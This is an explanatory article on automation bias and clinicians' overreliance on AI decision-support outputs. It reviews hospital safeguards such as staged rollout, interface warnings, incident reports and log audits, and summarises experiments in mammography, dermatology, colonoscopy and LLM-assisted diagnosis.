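# Overreliance on unconfirmed AI outputs in clinical decision support, and the use of staged rollout, interface warnings, incident reports and log audits against it

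## What overreliance on clinical AI is and how hospitals try to limit it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice during care. Older forms include alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Many newer ones use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT, which reads and writes text. These tools can propose a diagnosis or a treatment in full sentences. Both older and newer tools are sometimes wrong, and clinicians sometimes act on the wrong advice.

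Suppose a physician near the end of a long clinic sees a 74-year-old woman with a bladder infection. An LLM assistant in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds the clinic's patient records and orders, suggests nitrofurantoin, a common first-choice antibiotic, and explains why in two sentences. The drug would be a good choice for most such patients, but this woman's kidneys work at about a quarter of the normal rate. At that level, the drug reaches the urine poorly and can build up in the body. Last week's blood test, two clicks away in the record, shows the problem. The physician reads the suggestion, recognises the drug and signs the order without checking the test.

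A physician who signs an order based on an AI output without checking it against the patient, the record or another source has acted on an unconfirmed output. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or that the clinician should have checked and did not. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Both terms describe conduct, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from trust because people may also rely on a system to save time. A hospital that surveys its staff about their trust in a tool therefore does not learn how often they accept its errors.

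Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is doing something wrong because the AI advised it, as the physician did. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, describes another possible case, in which a doctor starts HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal (fungal) infection. An omission error is missing something because the AI did not flag it. The physician would have made an omission error by picking nitrofurantoin unaided and taking the absence of an alert as proof of safety. Despite its name, a commission error can also be withholding a treatment. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) use the term for a prescriber who leaves out a safe drug because of a false alert.

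These ideas came to medicine from aviation. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, compares today's clinicians with pilots of the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots changed the pilot's job from flying the aircraft to supervising it. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in automated cockpits and described the errors people make when they use a machine's prompts as a shortcut instead of looking carefully for themselves. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguished two ways people make commission errors. They may follow the machine without checking other information, or they may check, find a contradiction and follow the machine anyway. A reminder to check would help a physician who never opened the blood test, but not one who opened it and assumed the software had already taken it into account.

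### The two-by-two table

Measuring either failure requires knowing whether each output was right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) sort cases by whether the output was right and what the person did with it. The table applies their scheme to 200 suggestions at an imaginary clinic.

| | AI right (180 suggestions) | AI wrong (20 suggestions) |
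|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts | 171: appropriate reliance | 14: overreliance |
| Clinician rejects | 9: underreliance | 6: appropriate reliance |

Clinicians accepted 14 of the 20 wrong outputs (70%) and rejected 9 of the 180 right ones (5%). Neither rate can be worked out from the acceptance rate, which is the share of all AI outputs that users act on or leave unchanged, here 185 out of 200 (92.5%). A second clinic with the same tool might accept all 180 right outputs and only 5 of the 20 wrong ones. Its acceptance rate would also be 92.5%, but its clinicians would reject 75% of the wrong outputs, compared with 30% at the first clinic. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same objection to counting how often people agree with an AI in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance.

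Correct outputs usually outnumber wrong ones, so a measure that makes clinicians warier of every output can do more harm than good. Suppose a warning at the first clinic cut accepted errors from 14 to 4 but raised rejected correct suggestions from 9 to 27. Clinicians would accept 10 fewer errors but reject 18 more correct suggestions. Whether that is an improvement depends on the stakes in each case, because an accepted error may injure a patient, while rejecting a correct suggestion does harm only if the clinician's own plan was worse.

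The table does not record whether the physician checked the AI's suggestion, so one who verifies a correct suggestion and one who signs it unread are counted in the same cell. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) separates these cases by giving its simulated users three choices: solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify it. Accepting a correct output unchecked does no harm that day, but a clinician who has stopped checking will not catch the next error. The definition of overreliance therefore includes accepting an output without a needed check, even when the output turns out to be right.

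The table also doesn't show what the clinician would have done alone. If the physician had meant to prescribe nitrofurantoin anyway, the case still counts as overreliance, even though the AI changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis report that some researchers therefore ask people to decide before they see the advice, then look at the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. They count how often people who were initially wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right reject incorrect advice. This method is hard to use outside experiments because medical records seldom contain this initial decision.

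LLMs add another difficulty because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, their output can be partly correct. For example, a treatment plan may name the right drug at the wrong dose. Someone has to decide what counts as a wrong output before either rate is meaningful.

### Why checking lapses

Checking an AI output takes time immediately and helps only in the few cases where the output is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice, often an unconscious one, in which a person weighs the effort of doing the task alone or verifying the AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. The bladder infection took two clicks to check, but other checks take far more effort. A mark on a mammogram directs the reader to one spot, whereas verifying an LLM's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently, as Sánchez (2026) argues in *Augmentation or erosion?*.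 Clinicians may therefore have the strongest reason to skip the check when an error is hardest to see.

Time pressure makes it harder for clinicians to check AI outputs. The systematic review *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) lists workload, task complexity and time limits among the conditions that influence the bias. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds the end of a shift to these conditions. AHRQ notes that hospitals often introduce AI tools to lighten clinicians' workload, but that clinicians may review outputs less carefully to get that relief.

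Ibrahim and colleagues write that LLMs can also present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, so the wording doesn't prompt the reader to stop and check. An unsure colleague might hesitate. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

A record of past accuracy also discourages checking, and with better reason. A clinician who has seen fifty good suggestions expects the fifty-first to be good. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an economic model of people who check an AI's work, examines what happens when that expectation is too optimistic. In the model, workers spend less time checking when they expect fewer errors. In one example, a worker believes that the tool errs a tenth as often as it really does. The worker saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but ends up 33.5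 minutes worse off overall when the extra missed defects are counted. In general, underestimating the error rate by a factor of *m* causes a loss proportional to *m* − 1 − ln *m*, because the time saved grows only with the logarithm of *m* while the loss from missed defects grows linearly with *m*. Overestimating the error rate tenfold also wastes time, but the loss is only about a fifth as large as the loss from underestimating it tenfold.

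Minutes are a poor measure of a patient's injury. Under the model, a skipped check isn't always a mistake, because a well-informed worker would also check little when the stakes are low. The model does explain how improving a tool can create a problem, since a more accurate tool may make fewer errors while its users accept a larger share of them.

Each party may also rely on the others to take responsibility. The physician may assume that the developer tested the tool and the hospital approved it, while the developer and hospital count on the physician to be what AHRQ calls the "final filter". Skitka's questionnaire for people who had worked with an automated aid included statements that the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for parts of the task. A clinician has least reason to look again when the machine advises that a case is normal, and this is also when the shift of responsibility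 is reportedly strongest, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*.

### Four measures against it

Telling clinicians to be careful doesn't remove any of these pressures. Hospitals can also control who gets a tool and when, change what appears on the screen, and check afterwards for AI errors that clinicians accepted.

Staged rollout means giving a tool to a few users or sites first and widening access only after review. It works if someone finds the faults while the tool still affects few patients and can delay the next stage. The first stage is often shadow mode (also called silent mode), in which the tool runs on live cases and the hospital logs its outputs without showing them to clinicians. This gives the hospital evidence from its own patients. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe the lack of such evidence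 as a major gap in what is known about medical AI. Reviewers could compare a month of antibiotic suggestions with kidney results and find the nitrofurantoin fault before any patient received the drug on the AI's advice.

In shadow mode, an AI tool runs without showing its outputs to clinicians, so the outputs cannot bias them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, which describes a tool in Britain's National Health Service, lists this as one of shadow mode's advantages. However, a hospital cannot measure overreliance in shadow mode, because it can count the wrong outputs but cannot tell how many of them clinicians would have accepted. A plan for testing AI advice on heart-rhythm drugs, in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, therefore puts the study of automation bias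 after the shadow-mode phase, when clinicians can see the predictions.

A hospital group can test a tool during its rollout by using a stepped-wedge design. As *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains, every site begins without the tool, and sites then start using it at regular intervals in random order until all of them have it. Sites still waiting provide comparison data from the same months, which help separate the tool's effects from those of other changes, such as a flu season or a new group of trainees. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate them. The random order also prevents managers from starting with the most enthusiastic wards. However, the timetable brings the tool to every site, whereas staged rollout in the strict sense continues only if the review is favourable, so a stepped-wedge trial needs a rule for stopping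 early.

An interface warning is a message, colour or forced pause in the tool that tells the user to check an output. It can make acceptance slower or checking easier. A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes does neither. A panel that puts last week's kidney result beside the nitrofurantoin suggestion saves the physician two clicks and shows the evidence against the suggestion. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* stresses that designers choose whether a screen invites acceptance or supports verification, and Goddard and colleagues list the position of advice on the screen among the features that may reduce automation bias. But the user has to read the warning. *Deciding with the machine* describes a nurse who has seen dozens of false alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and now dismisses each new one by reflex. This habit of dismissing alerts unread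 because too many are unhelpful is called alert fatigue. It can turn a warning against overreliance into a cause of underreliance, because the nurse may dismiss a correct alert along with the false ones.

Incident reporting depends on people noticing that something went wrong. A pharmacist sees the nitrofurantoin order and files a report, a reviewer traces the order to the AI's suggestion, and the hospital corrects the tool or withdraws it. This process can easily fail because the pharmacist may not know that AI played any part. AHRQ therefore advises hospitals to consider adding AI-specific categories to their reporting systems, to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, and to give frontline staff a way to flag doubtful outputs. Accepted errors are also hard to report because the clinicians who accepted them did not recognise them. Reports can show how a failure came about, but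 hospitals cannot calculate the two rates from them because nobody reports the suggestions that went well.

A log audit can find overreliance that no one noticed. A usage log is a time-stamped record of each request to the AI, the output and what the user did next. An analyst could pull every nitrofurantoin suggestion for patients with failing kidneys and count how many physicians signed the order, including cases in which no one saw any harm. A reviewer must also judge from the record which outputs were wrong. Without this judgement, the audit gives only the acceptance rate. Sánchez warns that a near-zero override rate may reflect uncritical clinicians, an accurate model, or a workflow that gives clinicians no opportunity to disagree. If the audit does find overreliance, someone must alter the tool or talk to the staff to reduce it.

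## Experiments in which image readers were given wrong AI suggestions

Researchers can directly count how many AI errors readers accept if they decide in advance which suggestions will be wrong. Medical images suit such experiments because many readers can judge the same image and the researchers already know the right answer. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one, a purported AI system suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the radiologist then chose one. Category 2 means a harmless finding and routine screening, whereas category 4 usually leads to a biopsy. The researchers made the suggestions right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

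| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With right suggestions, the three groups scored within three points of one another, so a hospital that tested its readers only on such cases would see little difference between inexperienced and very experienced readers. The very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years of practice on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, but they still chose the wrong category for more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made the image look more suspicious than it was. Their average score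 on the study's measure of this bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced.

The ten correct suggestions at the start gave readers a reason to trust the system. In the next 40 cases, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, so the early record greatly overstated the accuracy that followed. Clinicians also learn to trust a good tool by using it, but few tools deteriorate so abruptly outside an experiment, except perhaps after a faulty software update. The experiment therefore measures how far radiologists follow wrong advice from a source they have learned to trust, and its results can't be used to estimate how many errors a working tool would cause in a month of screening. The high error rate might also have made some readers suspicious, which would have lowered the measured bias.

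The simulated AI affects the result too. A real system tends to fail on particular kinds of image, often unclear or unusual ones, whereas researchers can attach a wrong suggestion to an image that most radiologists would have read correctly. The radiologists also never read the same images unaided, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If they would have scored 60% alone, wrong suggestions lowered their score by about 40 points, but if they would have scored 40%, the drop was only about 20. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not as a demonstration of harm.

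Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an AuntMinnie news report on their July 2026 pilot study. The 60 cases in the analysis included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. Readers' median sensitivity on these cancers (the share they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, and the extra misses were omission errors.

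False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. Readers can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but no mark prompts them to look closer when the tool misses a cancer. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on cancers the tool missed (0.44 with AI, 0.47 without). Chen and colleagues advise vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, but a more sensitive threshold usually adds marks. Readers took 34 seconds over images with four or more marks and 25 seconds over images with none. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, and every reader did the unaided round first, so the 32-point drop may not carry over to routine screening.

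### How much experience protects a reader

In some other experiments, experience protected readers more than it did in the mammogram study. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in brain arteries) on 20 scans, with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that wrong AI suggestions don't affect very experienced readers.

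*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which residents assessed breast images alongside an LLM's estimate of cancer risk. When the researchers replaced the correct estimate with a wrong one, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 84.0% to 67.3%. Diagnostic accuracy dropped significantly among residents early in their training but held steady among advanced residents.

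A reader with a firm view of the image can compare it with the AI's answer, which would explain this pattern. However, the senior radiologists in the mammogram experiment did far worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones. A hospital that relies on a senior reader to catch the AI's errors should therefore test whether that reader actually catches them.

### Whether explanations help readers catch errors

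An explanation could expose an AI system's mistake, for example by highlighting normal tissue as the reason for suspecting cancer, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. RSNA reports that Dratsch suggested showing users the system's confidence and teaching them how it produces its suggestions. In the mammogram experiment, the simulated system displayed a heatmap and readers still followed many of its wrong suggestions, but there was no comparison group without the heatmap.

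Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared explanation formats directly. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short text and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, already an old model when the study ran in late 2025, in one of three forms:

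- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the five likeliest conditions with a short justification for each
- a chain of thought, which is a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

One case was a woman with a mass in an eye that had been blind for years and apparent tumours in her liver and bones. She had melanoma of the eye. In an example in the paper by Spitzer and colleagues, the step-by-step output named melanoma that had spread from the eye. The list began with metastatic carcinoma, a different kind of cancer, and didn't include melanoma.

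Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the bare diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list of five diagnoses (2.5 points) were small enough to be due to chance. When the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still gave it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the model's explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for conditions outside it. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise and correct the model's errors.

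Their data support that conclusion only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases when they saw its reasoning and in 25% to 31% when they saw the bare answer, so the reasoning had no clear advantage over giving no explanation. These rates come from different sets of cases, because GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, five when it gave a bare answer, and seven when it gave a list and only the first entry was counted. The rates also include mistakes that some radiologists would have made without any advice.

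Part of the 12.2-point gain came from better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, the step-by-step group no longer had a significant advantage. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases in which the format could matter most. Every group with AI was about 90% accurate or better on the remaining cases, so the model was probably right in most of them. These cases therefore provide little evidence about how radiologists handle its errors.

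### Skin images, lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison involving lay people and primary care physicians. It is the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Its main figures match those in Digital Health Insights' account of the journal version, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

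Each of the 623 lay participants judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays and measured how their accuracy changed compared with their unaided answers.

| What the participant saw with the AI's answer | Change when the AI was right (percentage points) | Change when the AI was wrong (percentage points) |
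|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation written by an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The LLM's text increased both the benefit of right answers and the harm of wrong ones. It could also make a mistake sound plausible. In one case the AI had misclassified a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma, and the LLM's text supported this by stating that "the shape of one half does not match the other half".

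Lay people who read LLM explanations still improved most overall, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for those given the plain answer, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same at other error rates, LLM explanations would give higher average accuracy than the plain answer whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. However, average accuracy is a poor guide here because missing a melanoma is much worse than mistaking a harmless mole for one.

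The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. Each typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The photographs covered 34 skin conditions, and the AI was right on about 79% of the photographs. With AI, the share of cases in which the physician's first diagnosis was correct rose by 21.5 percentage points. The rise was 25.8 points with the plain answer and 17.7 with LLM text, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any display, and Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, lead author Orson Xu explains that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it.

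The physicians' unaided accuracy was only 11.5%, so it could not fall much. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong diagnosis from the AI has accepted an error, but the case is scored as incorrect either way. To establish resilience, the researchers would need to report how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answers.

The study's measure of deference has a related weakness. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they misdiagnosed every image that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing any image correctly would miss two such images 78% of the time, and so would usually count as deferential. The definition therefore partly explains why deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI's answers. It could also explain some of the greater deference the researchers observed among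 320 medical students.

LLM explanations helped physicians judge whether their own answers were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. Among lay people, the explanations weakened this correlation when the AI was wrong. A physician who is rightly unsure might order a test or ask a dermatologist, so the benefit could matter in a clinic even if the first diagnosis is no better.

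Specialists may gain more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with AI alone to 82.7%, though 20 of them became less accurate. Overall accuracy also doesn't measure whether the explanations helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

### Detection without AI after a period of using it

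Readers need enough skill to notice an AI's mistakes, and regular use of the tool might weaken that skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues examined this possibility with software that marks possible polyps on the live video during a colonoscopy. They looked only at procedures done without the software, before and after the endoscopists began using it in other procedures. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

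HMP Global Learning Network reports that the rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and Romańczyk told *GI & Hepatology News*, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the endoscopists, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk speculated that overreliance on AI caused part of the drop.

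A before-and-after study of this kind can show that detection fell after the software arrived, but not that the software caused the fall. If doctors chose the software for patients at higher risk, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Busier schedules could also have lowered detection. The researchers' model adjusted for patients' age and sex and still linked exposure to AI with lower odds of finding an adenoma (odds ratio 0.69), but it couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings.

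Even if AI did cause the drop, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to having its help. Lost skill would require retraining, whereas attention might recover within weeks. Either problem would make a doctor less likely to find a polyp the software missed, but the study did not test how the endoscopists responded to the software's errors.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss in polyp detection in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the AI software, with it, and after its removal. The share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more was 31.9%, then 39.5%, then 36.3% among seven inexperienced endoscopists, and 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% among six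 experienced ones. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate in the last phase differed significantly from its rate in the first.

The two studies can both be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the endoscopists were still using AI in other procedures, whereas the Norwegian team measured it after the endoscopists had stopped using the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once exposure ends. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors had an average of about 17 months of further practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

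Other evidence suggests that there is no general loss of skill, but it has some of the same limits. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, and note that ordinary learning over that time makes the result hard to interpret. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, but their retrospective study covered only six endoscopists.

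A stronger test would randomly assign some endoscopists to use the software and others to work without it, then compare both groups in regular unaided sessions over the same months. The group without the software would show how much detection changes because of practice, workload and patient mix alone. A hospital that already uses the software everywhere can schedule unaided sessions and track detection in them, but without a comparison group, the cause of any decline would be uncertain for the same reasons.

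## The Pakistani trial of wrong ChatGPT advice

Teaching clinicians how AI goes wrong is an obvious way to try to reduce overreliance. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, and *NEJM AI* published it in April 2026.

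Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For every case, they could consult conventional diagnostic resources and a recommendation from GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT at the time. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases. They shuffled the order of the cases to keep physicians from noticing a pattern. Nobody had to use the AI's advice, but about 70% of participants in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

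The trial's registry record, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) recounts one from the trial's supplement. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation named ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited as evidence an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, that was not in the case. A physician could have caught the error by checking the case for the test.

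### How the researchers scored the answers

For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the registry record, the best choice of most likely diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9. Each of the other items earned at most one point. If supporting and opposing findings each earned up to one point per diagnosis, the maximum score was 30, and the choice of most likely diagnosis made up 60% of it.

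The researchers had first planned a different weighting. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), which they registered before the trial, gave the likeliest diagnosis at most two points, or about 9% of the total on the same assumption. The later weighting is easy to defend, since a wrong leading diagnosis can misdirect treatment. But under it the trial's two outcomes largely measure the same thing, so the second adds little independent support to the first.

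| Average score | Errors in three cases | No inserted errors | Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 73.3% | 84.9% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Likeliest diagnosis | 76.1% | 90.5% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The intervals are from the preprint. The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they are not simply one average minus the other.

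These averages understate the errors' effect in the altered cases, because they also cover three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If every physician answered every case, each group gave 132 answers. The unadjusted gap of 14.4 percentage points in identifying the most likely diagnosis then means 19 more misses in the group that received errors. If all 19 were among that group's 66 answers to altered cases, the errors caused a missed diagnosis in about 29% of those answers. Some physicians never consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

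The errors may also have affected the other three cases. A physician who caught an error might have distrusted the next recommendation and rejected it even though it was correct. Part of the gap would then be due to underreliance. Like the mammogram experiment, the trial had no unaided comparison, so the gap also includes the loss of help from correct advice.

### Whether the training helped

In this trial, 20 hours of AI training was not enough to prevent wrong advice from lowering physicians' scores. As Bihorac points out, everyone took the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with, and untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial therefore can't show that training made no difference to automation bias, as Ashoo (2026) claims in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*.

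Two plausible reasons for this are that physicians who know LLMs invent facts still have to identify which facts are invented, and that the trial allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per case for all the diagnoses, findings and next steps. Such errors seem hard to find even when finding them is the task. Ashoo describes a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026 in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the fabrications in medical information written by GPT-4o, and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

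Shorter teaching has also had limited success. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before working through cases with a chatbot, but they still did not reliably recognize whether its influence was helpful or harmful. A hospital can reasonably offer training, but it shouldn't treat completion of a course as evidence that staff will catch AI errors.

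### Automation bias or misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the trial's use of the term "automation bias" and argue that the result shows the effect of misinformation in general. Physicians might have made the same mistakes if a senior colleague had given them the same wrong advice. Both groups in the trial received advice from ChatGPT, so the comparison isolates the effect of the errors but does not show whether their source mattered.

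The myasthenia case supports the objection. A physician who believed the electromyogram existed could have reasoned soundly from this false evidence to the wrong diagnosis. This is still overreliance, because the physician should have checked the case, but it needn't involve any special deference to machines.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need another group that received the same altered text with a human specialist named as its source. Ideally, a fourth group would receive the correct text under the specialist's name. The researchers could then calculate how much the errors lowered scores under each label and subtract one loss from the other:

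(right AI advice − wrong AI advice) − (right human advice − wrong human advice)

A result near zero would favour the misinformation explanation, while a clearly positive one would mean that errors do more damage when physicians think they come from a machine. The trial would need many more than 22 physicians in each of the four groups. At that size, and with the same precision as in the original trial, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, so the trial could easily miss an automation effect of 5 points.

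*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the advice came from AI or from a human specialist. This fits the objection, but similar overall adoption does not show that physicians accept wrong advice equally often from both sources. Some people may even be more reluctant to accept advice from AI. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* cites two studies in which participants with negative attitudes towards AI accepted advice more often when told that it came from a person.

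Part of the dispute is about how to define automation bias. The AEA RCT Registry entry defines it as the tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which covers a later trial of warnings shown beside ChatGPT's advice, defines it as "the uncritical acceptance of automated output". Neither definition requires machines to be more persuasive than people. The earlier trial did find automation bias under the first definition, but to meet the second it would also have to show that physicians accepted the advice uncritically, which their scores alone can't establish.

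The choice of safeguards depends partly on why physicians accept bad advice. If they defer to machines in particular, a hospital could make the tool's wording less authoritative or remind users that a machine wrote the advice. Such reminders would do little if any confident, well-argued mistake misleads physicians just as much, whoever wrote it. Other safeguards should help under either explanation, so a hospital can adopt them before the dispute is settled. It could place the relevant test results beside the advice. Software could also check whether each test the AI cites exists in the record, which would have exposed the missing electromyogram.

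Even if physicians are equally susceptible to human and machine errors, a machine error can affect more patients. A specialist's mistaken belief affects the patients that specialist is asked about, but a fault in a widely used tool can reach every clinician who consults it about a similar case.

### A voice copilot that made its own mistakes

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied errors that an AI system made on its own. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o, while a separate AI assistant built on the same model listened. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, the assistant displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses and suggested questions and examinations. In the other 120, it ran without showing the physicians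 anything. The physicians could not use outside diagnostic aids in either condition.

The assistant also ran in the unassisted consultations, so the researchers could estimate how often physicians would have made the same mistake without seeing its advice. They compared each physician's first diagnosis with the diagnoses the assistant rated highly likely. In the table, the assistant is assumed to have been right unless the researchers classified it as wrong.

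| Physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's | Suggestions shown | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| When the assistant was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| When the assistant was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

When the assistant was wrong, physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of consultations if they could see its output and in 40% if they couldn't. Not all of the 57% in the first column can therefore be attributed to the assistant. Difficult cases can mislead a physician and an AI in the same way. The physician also chose the questions, so one who pursued a mistaken idea may have led the assistant towards it.

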